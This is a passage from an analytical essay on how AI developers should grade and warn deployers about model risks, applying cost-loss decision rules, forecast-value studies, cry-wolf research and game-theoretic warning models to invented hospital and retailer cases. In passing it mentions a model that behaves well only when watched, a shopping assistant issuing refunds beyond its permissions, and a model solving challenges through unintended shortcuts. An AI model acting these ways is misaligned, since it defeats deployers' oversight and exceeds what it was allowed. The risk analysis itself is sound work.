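Suppose the developer warns deployers whenever a model is graded elevated or high, without telling them the grade. Harm would follow 16% of these warnings if nobody protected themselves. That is well above the hospital's ratio but below the retailer's, so the retailer should ignore the warnings. If it acted on them, it would pay almost twice as much as if it never protected itself.

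If the developer warns only on "high", the retailer can follow the warnings and save a little. But the hospital would still face a 3% risk when no warning came, because most of the harmful deployments have lower grades. Since 3% is above its ratio, the hospital should protect itself whether or not it is warned.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined five-day yes-or-no forecasts of rain for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. Users with cost-loss ratios near 30% got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 20% or above 60% got none. When the forecasters supplied probabilities and each user acted at their own threshold, every user gained more than from the yes-or-no forecast, and a much wider range of users gained something.

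A developer has good reason to pass on the probability, or at least the grade with an estimate of what it means. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that forecasters who issue unequivocal forecasts implicitly make assumptions about their users' cost-loss ratios. A forecaster who gives probabilities lets users choose their own threshold for acting.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar division of labour. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements, because how sure they need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be (described in Kaivanto and Steel). Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should only report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them. A developer that sends a yes-or-no warning is judging how serious a mistake would be for the hospital, whose patients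 and finances the developer knows little about.

A developer that reported probabilities would still make some value judgements. Heather Douglas, another philosopher whom Kaivanto and Steel discuss, extends Rudner's argument to decisions made while producing the evidence, such as whether to classify a tumour as malignant. Google DeepMind made a similar decision when it counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved through unintended shortcuts. But a deployer can allow for such a judgement if the developer explains it, as DeepMind did.

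The developer could also sort deployers by exposure and send each group its own advice, without needing exact figures. In the invented example, any deployer with a ratio between 0.7% and 10% should act on "elevated", and any with a ratio between 10% and 51% should wait for "high". The hospital could have underestimated its ratio fivefold and still made the right choice. A short questionnaire about what the model can access and how much harm a break-in would do might be enough to put most deployers in the right group.

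### Which guidance people follow

Probabilities help only if people use them well. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this by having 240 students at an American university play a cost-loss game for real money.

In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the other half. All of them knew that the chance of loss would average 50% over the game. Each cost level had four groups of 30 students. One group received no forecast, one saw the exact probability for the round, one received advice to "take the risk" or "take the cost", and one received both the probability and the advice. The advice followed the cost-loss rule exactly, and the students knew that following it would earn them the most money on average.

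The 75-token game is closer to a deployer's position, because doing nothing is the better choice unless a forecast shows unusual danger. In rounds where the probability was high enough that students should pay, those who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, those who received only the advice paid 62% of the time, and those who received both paid 82% of the time. Students without a forecast paid in 22% of these rounds.

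When the right choice was to take the risk, students who received only advice chose correctly in 86% of rounds, compared with 81% for students who saw only the probability, a small but statistically significant difference. Showing people probabilities instead of advice led to a few more unnecessary payments but far fewer failures to pay when paying was the right choice.

In the 25-token game, it made sense to pay unless the forecast showed unusual safety. Again, students who saw probabilities did better. When not paying was the right choice, they chose it 94% of the time, compared with 68% for students who received only advice. So probabilities did not help simply by frightening people into paying.

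Bolton and Katok attribute much of the difference to false alarms. Students became less willing to depart from their default after more forecasts had turned out wrong, and this effect was stronger among those who received advice without a probability. A second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75 tokens, tested whether explaining how the advice was calculated would help. The explanation weakened the effect of false alarms a little but did not significantly improve students' choices. As before, adding the probability made them much more likely to pay when they should.

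The experiment favoured advice because all the students in a group had the same cost and the same possible loss, so the same advice was right for everyone. Bolton and Katok note that advice suited to one user may be wrong for another, and that they did not study this. Advice sent to both the hospital and the retailer could also be right for one and wrong for the other.

The experiment also favoured probabilities because the ones on the screen were exactly correct. Students found out after every round whether the loss had occurred, while a deployer might wait years and never learn whether a warning was justified. A hospital board also has more at stake than a student earning about $17. The results are good evidence that adding a probability makes a recommendation work better when it asks people to change what they are doing, but weaker evidence about how boards would treat a probability that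 the developer only partly trusts.

### Unknown costs and base rates

The hospital may not know its cost-loss ratio. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) finds that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to say how they weigh misses against false alarms, or are unaware of how they do it. Formal calculations are uncommon even in medicine. Kaivanto and Steel cite a survey of the medical literature from 1976 to 1997 that found only 14 articles combining a cost-benefit ratio with an ROC curve.

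One way around this is to ask about preferences. Richardson describes offering a user a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed cost and a gamble on the best or worst outcome, then changing the odds until the user has no preference. The odds at that point give the threshold. A hospital's managers could answer such a question without putting a price on every stolen record.

The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. The tuberculosis ratio of 1/400 came from a 1971 study that asked physicians about the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient, to society, and to their own self-esteem and reputation. A developer choosing a warning threshold would be similarly tempted to count the sales it would lose from a false alarm. Most of the harm from a miss falls on deployers and the public, so a developer would warn too rarely if it counted only its own losses.

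The base rate is harder to obtain. According to the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, a forecast user in practice would choose a threshold based on how well past forecasts performed. Forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but the developer of a new model has no comparable record.

Building a record can take a long time. Swets and colleagues describe a guide for predicting violence among criminal patients in Canada. The researchers behind it followed more than 600 men for an average of about seven years after discharge, and found that 55% of those with high scores committed a new violent offence, compared with 19% of those with low scores. Developers would replace an AI model many times during seven years of follow-up. Swets and colleagues also report that attempts to apply some such guides to new populations have failed, so even a good record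 for one generation of models might mislead people about the next.

In the invented example, the right decision changes with the base rate. If the base rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, an "elevated" grade would mean a 1.1% chance of harm, and the hospital should act only on "high". The retailer should never act, because even "high" would mean only a 9% chance of harm. If the base rate were 20%, the retailer should act on "elevated" and the hospital should act whatever the grade.

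A deployer can still use the rule by calculating the base rate above which it should act. For the hospital, the threshold for acting on "elevated" is about 0.9%, so it only has to judge whether harm is more or less common than that, which is easier than estimating the rate itself. But the calculation also assumes that the developer knows how often harmful and harmless deployments receive each grade, and nobody has measured this for AI models.

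The rarer a harm is, the better a test must separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Stephenson shows that following warnings beats never protecting only if the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate exceeds the slope in his formula. For a harm with a base rate of one in 10,000, a hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 2% would need warnings to be about 200 times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. Nobody has the records to show that an AI evaluation separates cases this well. The requirement is lower when the possible loss is much larger, so a warning about a rare catastrophe can still be worth acting on.

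### Partial protection

Isolating the model would not prevent every loss. Richardson accounts for this by dividing the cost of protection by the part of the loss protection can prevent. If isolation prevents only half of the hospital's $1 million loss, the ratio rises from 2% to 4%, and the hospital should still act on "elevated". If it prevents a tenth, the ratio is 20% and the hospital should wait for "high".

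A nonspecific signal makes this problem worse because the deployer doesn't know which harm to protect against. Suppose the hospital faces three equally likely and equally severe kinds of harm, and isolation prevents only one of them. The combined probability of harm then has to be three times as high for isolation to be worthwhile as it would if isolation prevented all three. The developer could lower this threshold by ruling out one or both of the harms that isolation doesn't prevent, even if it learned nothing about the overall risk.

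A warning has little value when no measure available to the deployer would help. Kaivanto and Steel make a similar point about a disease with no effective treatment, where doctors lose little by missing a case, however severe it is.

### One harm, many deployers

Users of weather forecasts can treat their risks on different days as roughly independent, but deployers of one model share the same test result and possibly the same weakness. If 100 hospitals like Deployer A use a model with an elevated grade and their risks are independent, about ten of them will suffer a loss, at a total cost near $10 million. If one flaw exposes them all together, the average loss is the same, but there is a 90% chance that nothing happens and a 10% chance of losing $100 million.

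For a single hospital, the rule gives the same result whether an attack hits it alone or hits others too, unless a shared attack would increase its own loss. It might well do so, because the hospital could not send patients to neighbours that were also under attack, and security firms would be short of staff. A developer, insurer or government that cares about the total loss has a further reason to act early.

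Stephenson's results suggest how much earlier to warn. In his example, the base rate is one in 30 and the cost-loss ratio is 10%. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept a false alarm rate of 8%, while one who wants to limit unusually large total losses should accept 23%. On the ROC curve he assumes, that increase would raise the hit rate from about 48% to 75%. Stephenson studied one user facing a series of independent events, so the figures don't transfer directly to many deployers facing the same event. But he expects dependence between events to make the total loss more variable, which would strengthen the case for tolerating false alarms.

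Shared results also have a drawback. If the developer is wrong about the model, that one mistake produces false alarms at all 100 hospitals, and each pays for protection it did not need.

### The precautionary reply

When losses are this serious and probability estimates this poor, some people would ignore the probabilities and have deployers protect themselves against the worst case. The strict version of this is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The hospital's worst outcome is a $20,000 bill if it isolates the model and a $1 million loss if it does nothing, so under this rule it should isolate the model.

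The rule needs no base rate, but it gives the same answer for every grade. Even for a model graded low, the retailer would have to spend $20,000 to avoid an average loss of about $420. Since no result could change the decision, developers would have no reason to warn deployers, or even to grade models for them.

Partial protection can reverse the choice under maximin. If there is any chance that an attack succeeds despite isolation, the worst outcome of isolating is a loss of $1,020,000, compared with $1 million for doing nothing. Under maximin, the hospital should then do nothing. Stronger measures also have bad outcomes. If the hospital cancels the project, it might lose a tool that would have caught a dangerous drug interaction, so even the cautious choice depends on which worst cases the hospital includes.

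A milder precaution keeps the probabilities but lowers the threshold. Richardson shows that this is reasonable for risk-averse users, and thinks that most users probably are risk-averse. A small hospital that would have to close after losing $1 million might sensibly act at a probability of 1% instead of 2%. It is hard to decide how far to lower the threshold, because each reduction brings more false alarms. If these make deployers less likely to respond to later warnings, Roulston and Smith's model supports raising the threshold above the cost-loss ratio instead.

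## What repeated false alarms do to people's response

Roulston and Smith argue for a higher warning threshold on the assumption that people respond less after false alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It is a form of habituation, the weakening of people's response after repeated warnings. Most laboratory experiments find the effect, but its size varies across studies of real disasters, and some of those find no effect.

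### Four kinds of alarm fatigue

"Alarm fatigue" can mean any of four problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. One is sensory habituation, in which people stop noticing a signal that is constantly present, as a nurse may stop hearing a monitor that beeps all day. This can happen even if the monitor is always right, and changing the sound might help.

People who lose trust still notice the warning but decide that it is probably wrong, and they may be justified. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that harm follows half of its warnings, and ten independent warnings in a row turn out false. The hospital should doubt the claim, because the chance of such a run is about one in a thousand. If the developer had claimed only 10%, the chance would be about 35%, and the same ten false alarms would give the hospital little reason to ignore later warnings.

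Overload comes from the number of alerts. A security team may trust every alert it receives and still lack the time to read them all.

People who respond less to one source of warnings can also come to respond less to others. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, fears that people who receive too many alerts about missing persons will switch alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. Similarly, careless notices from one AI developer could make the hospital respond less to another developer's.

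### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A hospital complies if it isolates a model after a warning, and relies on the alarm if it leaves a model connected because no warning has come. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, while missed problems should reduce reliance.

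Nautilus describes an online experiment, led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden, in which participants saw ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not a forecast warned of danger, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety.

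Bolton and Katok found something similar in their 25-token game, in which students normally paid for protection. Wrong forecasts made students less willing to stop paying. A student who followed the advice to take the risk and then lost 100 tokens had, in effect, experienced a miss.

A developer's failure to warn could therefore do harm beyond the attack itself. After an attack without a warning, hospitals might stop treating the developer's silence as good news and pay to isolate every later model, including the safe ones. But they had no reason to treat silence as good news unless the developer had said which results it would warn about.

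### Electric shocks and tornadoes

Much of the research goes back to Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who published *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* in 1984. He threatened people in his laboratory with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made people trust the alarm system less. A cancelled shock is plainly a false alarm, but warnings outside the laboratory often leave people unsure whether they were in danger.

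About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Weather researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, which differs from the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. It controlled for factors including tornado strength and how much advance warning people had. When the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

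These effects on casualties, the outcome that matters most, are large. But Simmons and Sutter could not tell from casualty data whether people had ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways that their model did not capture.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of warning records for each person's county. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action after a tornado warning.

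The residents seemed to have little idea how often their warnings were wrong. On average, they estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the actual average was about 87%, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess future warnings. They reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

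The survey has weaknesses too. People may misremember what they did or exaggerate how careful they were. For about 30% of participants, every recorded tornado warning in their county had been false, so the survey mostly compared places with many false alarms to places with even more. It is also puzzling that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. Perhaps those who pay close attention to warnings both act on them and notice when they are wrong.

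Other tornado studies don't settle the matter. Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. According to Lim and colleagues, respondents in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although they too could not estimate the ratio. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and misses lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond. In a briefing note, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) concludes that a high false alarm ratio makes warnings less effective over time at getting people to act early.

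This evidence most plausibly points to a moderate cry-wolf effect. The casualty figures are hard to explain if false alarms have no effect. But the surveys suggest that people can still take warnings seriously when the false alarm ratio is very high, perhaps because a false tornado warning often comes with a real storm.

The effect can be much stronger when there was never any danger. Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies downstream of a dam with a warning siren. In July 2020, a crew working on the system set off the siren by accident, and residents heard a recorded message that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is one town's experience, but about two false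 alarms a year may be enough to stop people responding.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

If false alarms lead to deaths, forecasters could warn less often, as American tornado forecasters have done. One expert said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years but that they now used "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

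Simmons defended the change to the newspaper, but his study gives it only limited support. He and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse, though better forecasts would help.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which participants decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. A computer aid advised them, and its threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the probability of freezing was above 20%. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the nights.

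| Probability of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without advice to salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Participants made worse decisions when the threshold was very low or very high. Moving it from 20% to 30% did not significantly change how well they followed the advice or how good their decisions were. This may be because, as the table shows, doubling the threshold from 20% to 40% reduced the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 53%, while the number of missed freezing nights rose from 2 to 11. Participants might hardly notice the drop in false alarms, and at 40% the aid missed most of the nights on which they needed salt.

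A developer would face a similar problem if its tests did not separate dangerous cases from harmless ones well. Even if it raised the warning threshold a lot, most warnings would still be false, so deployers would have little more reason to trust them. The developer would also miss more real dangers. If the tests separated the cases well, a higher threshold would reduce the false alarm ratio more and might be worth the extra misses.

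### Thousands of alerts a day

Computer security teams have a far worse false alarm problem than tornado forecasters. Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts check alerts from software that monitors for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications, one of which linked only about 0.01% of alerts at a single large site to true attacks. At five minutes per alert, an analyst there would work more than 800 hours for every alert linked to an attack. When attacks are this rare, even very accurate software raises mostly false alarms.

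Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three measures: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, the share of alerts on which they reach no decision, and how much their accuracy falls during a shift. A centre has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds the level it can tolerate. This definition mainly describes overload, and a centre could meet it even if its analysts did not distrust the software.

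Under this pressure, analysts write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. These habits save time but leave gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from tests on public datasets, and only a few of the studies in the review were done in working centres.

Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms in intensive care units can cause alarm fatigue among nurses, which can raise the risk of accidents and death. Nurses can't switch off every alarm or take their time checking each one, so their fatigue may combine all four kinds.

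### Rare harms and warnings that backfire

Accurate warnings can lose influence even when people aren't overloaded, because people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. One explanation is that they rely on small samples of their own experiences. Suppose a hospital manager judges a developer's warnings by remembering the last five. If harm follows 10% of warnings, there is a 59% chance that none of those five was followed by harm. In that case, the manager would conclude that the warnings were safe to ignore, although a hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 2% should act on every one.

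In *Warning*, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) argue that this tendency can make a warning backfire even when it provides new and important information. Their model combines the tendency with the observations that a warning can draw attention to the behaviour it warns against, and that this behaviour is often rewarding, as texting while driving usually is.

The model predicts that a warning will at first increase a behaviour that people were unlikely to consider otherwise. Suppose that without a warning, 5% of people would think of clicking a risky link and 80% of those would click, so 4% click in total. A warning makes everyone think of clicking but dissuades most of them, so 20% click. If 60% had thought of clicking anyway, the same warning would have reduced the share who click from 48% to 20%.

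The model also predicts that if a loss is unlikely, more people will choose the behaviour as they gain experience. Most people who click the link lose nothing and get what they wanted, so they click again. Erev and colleagues found support for both predictions in an experiment on risky clicks. Two more experiments extended the findings to more complex situations, involving danger zones and misinformation.

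This could happen to a deployer if the warning described a useful way to use the model. For example, a developer might tell the retailer not to let its shopping assistant issue refunds without human approval, because the model sometimes exceeds its permissions. A manager who had never considered automatic refunds might then try them and find that they save staff time every day. Months without a problem would encourage the retailer to automate more. The danger is smaller if the developer asks the deployer to add a protection, such as isolating the model, because this does not suggest a tempting new use.

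### What changes the effect

The burden of responding probably matters a lot. Sheltering from a tornado may take a few minutes at home, which could help explain why people in the southeastern survey reported relief after false alarms. In Carnation, a false alarm meant leaving home and sitting in traffic while expecting a flood. These cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the burden. Still, a developer would be wise to recommend measures that take little time or money when it can, because a hospital that spent $20,000 on a false alarm has more reason to resent the warning than one that spent an afternoon changing permissions.

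Stating probabilities in warnings has the best experimental support. When LeClerc and Joslyn showed participants the probability of freezing along with the advice, participants followed the advice more and made better decisions, which agrees with Bolton and Katok's results. When the chance of harm is 10%, a warning that only tells the hospital to isolate the model will look wrong nine times out of ten. If the warning also states the probability, the hospital will know in advance to expect those false alarms.

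The evidence that explanations help is much weaker. The explanation Bolton and Katok tested did little to improve students' choices. But students read it before they started playing, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining a particular false alarm afterwards helps.

Two real cases suggest that such an explanation has limits. In January 2018, a phone alert falsely told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was coming, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Carnation residents soon learned that workers had caused the first false alarm, but this did little to reassure them when the siren kept going off.

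An explanation might be more useful in AI because a false alarm there can have two different causes. The developer may have made a mistake in its test, or the danger may have been real but no attacker took advantage of it. The hospital has good reason to trust the developer's next warning less after a testing mistake, but not after a correct estimate of a 10% risk is followed by a year without an attack. It can't tell which happened unless the developer says so.

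The timing of a warning also affects how people respond to it. In five experiments, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) compared warnings given before people had made any choices with warnings given after safe experience. The early warnings had two separate advantages beyond the information they contained. A hospital that has used a model for six months without trouble may therefore take a warning less seriously than one that receives the same warning before it starts using the model. Developers can often give the earlier warning because they test models before release.

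People also respond more to concrete warnings. David Modic and a colleague tested messages about harmful websites and described the results on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. People ignored a general message that a page "might harm your computer", but paid attention to one that said the page would try to install software to steal their bank details. Deployers may likewise ignore warnings about nonspecific AI results, but a developer that invents a vivid attack to get their attention makes its warning more likely to turn out false.

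### A risk team with a few notices a year

None of these studies observed an organisation deciding how to respond to a written notice of AI risk. Most participants were students or members of the public who chose for themselves, often within seconds or minutes. A hospital's risk team has days to read a notice, can ask the developer questions, and can look up what happened after earlier notices. It also has to justify its spending to managers who may see only that nothing went wrong.

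Sensory habituation should hardly affect a team that receives only a few notices a year from a developer, because they are too rare for people to stop noticing them. Overload still might, because the people who read these notices may also handle security alerts and notices from other suppliers. If they sort their work by severity, as analysts in security operations centres do, they could leave a notice that names no particular harm until last.

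Issuing few warnings does not protect the team from the cry-wolf effect either. The counties surveyed by Lim and colleagues averaged about two and a half tornado warnings a year over five years, and Carnation had a similar rate of about two false alarms a year. Yet most of the tornado evidence shows a modest effect or none, while Carnation's residents largely stopped evacuating. People's beliefs about what caused the false alarms may have mattered more than how many they received.

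It takes longer to learn whether an AI notice was right than it did in either of these cases. The siren in Carnation was plainly wrong within an hour, and a tornado warning expires the same day. A notice without a date may never prove clearly right or wrong. This could slow the loss of trust, because no single notice is clearly a false alarm. But the team could also never see a notice proved right, and come to regard them all as paperwork.

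Other people's reactions may then have more influence. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, told Nautilus that people often look at what others are doing before they respond to an alarm. During the Hawaii alert, neighbours talked it over in driveways and online. The hospital's team would probably call other hospitals or its software supplier. If they had decided to do nothing, the team might do the same, even if the hospital had more to lose.

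Hospitals can correct a misleading run of experience by sharing their records. If a developer correctly estimates that harm will follow 10% of its notices, a team that receives three notices a year still has a 53% chance of seeing only false alarms in two years. A hundred such hospitals would have 600 cases over the same period, and about 60 of those would have ended in harm if nobody had acted. The combined rate would be less reliable if the hospitals shared the same weakness, but it would still be a better guide than any one team's memory.

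## How a warner's credibility should affect the decision to warn

A developer that warns the hospital about one model will probably want to warn it about a later one, and the hospital's response to the second warning will depend partly on what happened after the first. The cost-loss rule leaves this out because it treats each warning as the only one. A developer that looks further ahead might hold back a doubtful warning so that hospitals still listen when it has a more serious one. But it might also warn sooner, because a hospital that is attacked without having been warned has reason to distrust the developer afterward.

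Researchers have analysed this trade-off with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their advice depends largely on whether the danger comes from someone who can react to the warning.

### An agency with a reputation to protect

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) was written with the World Health Organization (WHO) in mind. WHO can declare an international health emergency but can't make governments act on it, so it depends on them believing the declaration.

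Their model has two players, a public agency and a stakeholder who can take precautions. Harmful events recur, and before each one the agency alone receives early information and decides what to tell the stakeholder. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. The two players may also want different things. De Véricourt explains in *Warning against a pandemic* that governments look after their own people while WHO tries to protect the whole world, so a government that fully trusts a warning may still do less than WHO wants. Governments compare the warnings with the outbreaks that follow, and both false alarms and failures to warn can damage WHO's credibility.

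The agency's best policy depends on its reputation. If its reputation is moderate, it should disclose everything it knows. If its reputation is low, it should downplay threats, and if its reputation is high, it should sometimes exaggerate them. In both cases, it should distort more the closer its reputation is to the moderate range.

Some of this makes intuitive sense. When few people would act on a warning, the agency gives up little by withholding it and can choose its messages for their effect on its record. A trusted agency can exaggerate to get people to take precautions they would otherwise skip, because they will act on its warnings even if they know it sometimes exaggerates. Exaggeration may also protect its reputation, since a false alarm is weaker evidence that the agency's information is bad if people know it also warns in doubtful cases.

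De Véricourt offers the model as a possible explanation for WHO's behaviour and thinks some strategic disclosure may not be bad for society. But he considered it too early to say whether the model explained WHO's delay in declaring an emergency over COVID-19. WHO might instead have misread limited and ambiguous information.

### An attacker who can wait

Unlike the viruses that WHO warns about, a terrorist may change plans in response to a warning. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model a government defending the public against a terrorist who can postpone an attack. When the government warns the public, people become more alert and the terrorist decides to wait. The warning has worked, but because no attack follows, it loses credibility. People conclude that it was a false alarm and respond less to the next one.

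Bakshi and Pinker look for the equilibrium, in which neither the government nor the terrorist could do better by changing only their own plan. They find that the prospect of false alarms can lead either to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. This is probably because ending a warning gives the terrorist the opportunity he was waiting for, while saving warnings for the worst threats leaves people less prepared for other threats. Either outcome can occur even if the government is competent and has no political motive. One surprising result is that the government may issue warnings more often when they become more costly.

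Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide separately when to warn the public and when to deploy security forces. Pinker's earlier paper, *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (2007), explains that warnings are cheap but lose their effect through false alarms, while trained guards can stop an attack directly but are expensive and have to be in the right place. Similarly, an AI developer can watch accounts more closely for misuse without telling hospitals to do anything, so hospitals don't become less willing to respond to a later warning.

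An attacker's ability to wait can help the defenders. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who advises a decision maker about an adversary. In each period, the expert receives an unreliable private signal of whether an attack is feasible. The expert's warnings are "cheap talk", which means that sending them carries no direct penalty and the expert has not committed to any rule for sending them, so the expert is free to exaggerate. By delaying an attack, the adversary can make even an honest warning look false, which tires the decision maker. But delay also makes exaggeration riskier for the expert, who already has to worry about too many false alarms. If the expert exaggerates less as a result, the decision maker has more reason to listen, and both can end up better off than if the adversary could not wait.

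Kolb and Conitzer find that in other cases both benefit when the expert can exaggerate, because this leads to more defensive action and longer delays. Delay helps a hospital if it uses the time to repair the weakness.

An uneventful period after a warning doesn't prove that the warning was wrong. Maxwell, a retired US Army Special Forces colonel, made this argument after a terrorism alert for a holiday weekend on which no attack took place. He wanted commentators to explain how the alert might have helped prevent one. That is reasonable, but the same defence could be made for every false alarm, including careless ones. A hospital that had been warned could look for better evidence in its network records, which might show a failed break-in attempt.

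### Misuse and malfunction

The models with an adversary apply to misuse, such as a criminal using an AI model to attack the hospital. They apply less well if the criminal doesn't know about the warning, since he then has no reason to wait. A developer that writes privately to deployers has an advantage here over a government that warns a whole country. Richter (2025) describes research suggesting that agencies that announce new security technology may inadvertently help attackers identify which locations are defended and how. A public notice telling hospitals to isolate a model could similarly prompt criminals to look for hospitals that haven't done so.

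How much an attacker gains by waiting also depends on the type of protection. If the hospital asks its staff to watch the model closely, they will eventually tire or move to other work. If it isolates the model from the rest of the network, the protection lasts as long as the hospital keeps the model isolated, and the attacker may give up or choose another victim. So a developer worried about misuse has some reason to recommend lasting changes over extra vigilance.

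Malfunctions differ from attacks because there may be no one waiting for the deployer to lower its guard. If the retailer's shopping assistant sometimes issues refunds without permission, it will probably do so whether or not the retailer has recently received a warning. A quiet year without extra protection is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the retailer thinks it equally likely that the annual chance of serious harm is 10%, as the developer claims, or only 1%. After one quiet year, the probability that the developer was right falls only from 50% to about 48%. If the retailer protected itself during that year, it learned even less. An important exception is a model that behaves well when it expects people to be watching. If a deployer relaxed its monitoring after a quiet year, it could give such a model an opportunity to cause harm, much as it would a human attacker.

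Even without an adversary, good protection can make a warning look mistaken. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a government whose people doubt that the expense was necessary if it intervenes strongly and contains a crisis, but blame it for the damage if it does little. The dilemma eases for the first society to face a crisis if another society faces the same one later, because people can compare the two. A developer could similarly compare deployers that acted on a warning with deployers that didn't, but would have to allow for the chance that those that acted were more exposed to begin with.

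Alizamir and colleagues' model fits AI developers in some respects. Developers keep releasing new AI systems, see their test results before deployers do, and can't rearrange a hospital's network themselves. The results also hold in some form when the agency's information is imperfect and when its audience varies. But the agency's reputation in the model changes as people see whether harm occurs, whereas deployers seldom learn whether a nonspecific warning was right. A developer's reputation may depend more on whether its documents are accurate and whether it hid a result that later became known.

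For this reason, a developer should be wary of using the model to justify downplaying or exaggerating its results. The developer would need to know how much deployers trust it, and could lose far more trust if they discovered the distortion than it would through an ordinary false alarm. It can consider its credibility when choosing a warning threshold and still honestly report results that cross that threshold.

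### How much response a lower threshold can lose

The invented example gives an idea of how much credibility matters. Protecting itself whenever a model is graded elevated or high saves the hospital an average of $39,350 per model, compared with never protecting itself. Acting only on "high" saves $19,220. If the hospital ignores some warnings at random, it gets only part of these savings. Let *r*₁ be the share of warnings it acts on when the developer warns at "elevated" and above, and *r*₂ the share when the developer warns only at "high". The lower threshold is better for the hospital when

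39,350 × *r*₁ > 19,220 × *r*₂,

or when *r*₁ is more than about 49% of *r*₂. If the hospital would act on 80% of the rarer warnings, it would have to act on fewer than 39% of the more frequent ones before the developer did better by raising the threshold.

The response could fall that far. The lower threshold produces about seven times as many warnings, and if nobody took precautions, 84% of them would be false alarms, compared with 49% at the higher threshold. Most of the tornado evidence suggests a smaller drop in response, although the residents of Carnation show that a larger one is possible. Successful precautions make the developer's record look even worse. If hospitals act on 80% of warnings and their precautions always work, harm will follow only about 2% of "elevated" warnings instead of 10%.

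Stating the grade in each warning would help, because the hospital could then ignore some "elevated" warnings and still take "high" ones seriously. Acting on "elevated" warnings as well as "high" ones saves an additional $20,130 per model. If the hospital acted on one in five "elevated" warnings, the developer would still be right to send them unless sending them reduced the share of "high" warnings the hospital acted on by more than about 21 percentage points.

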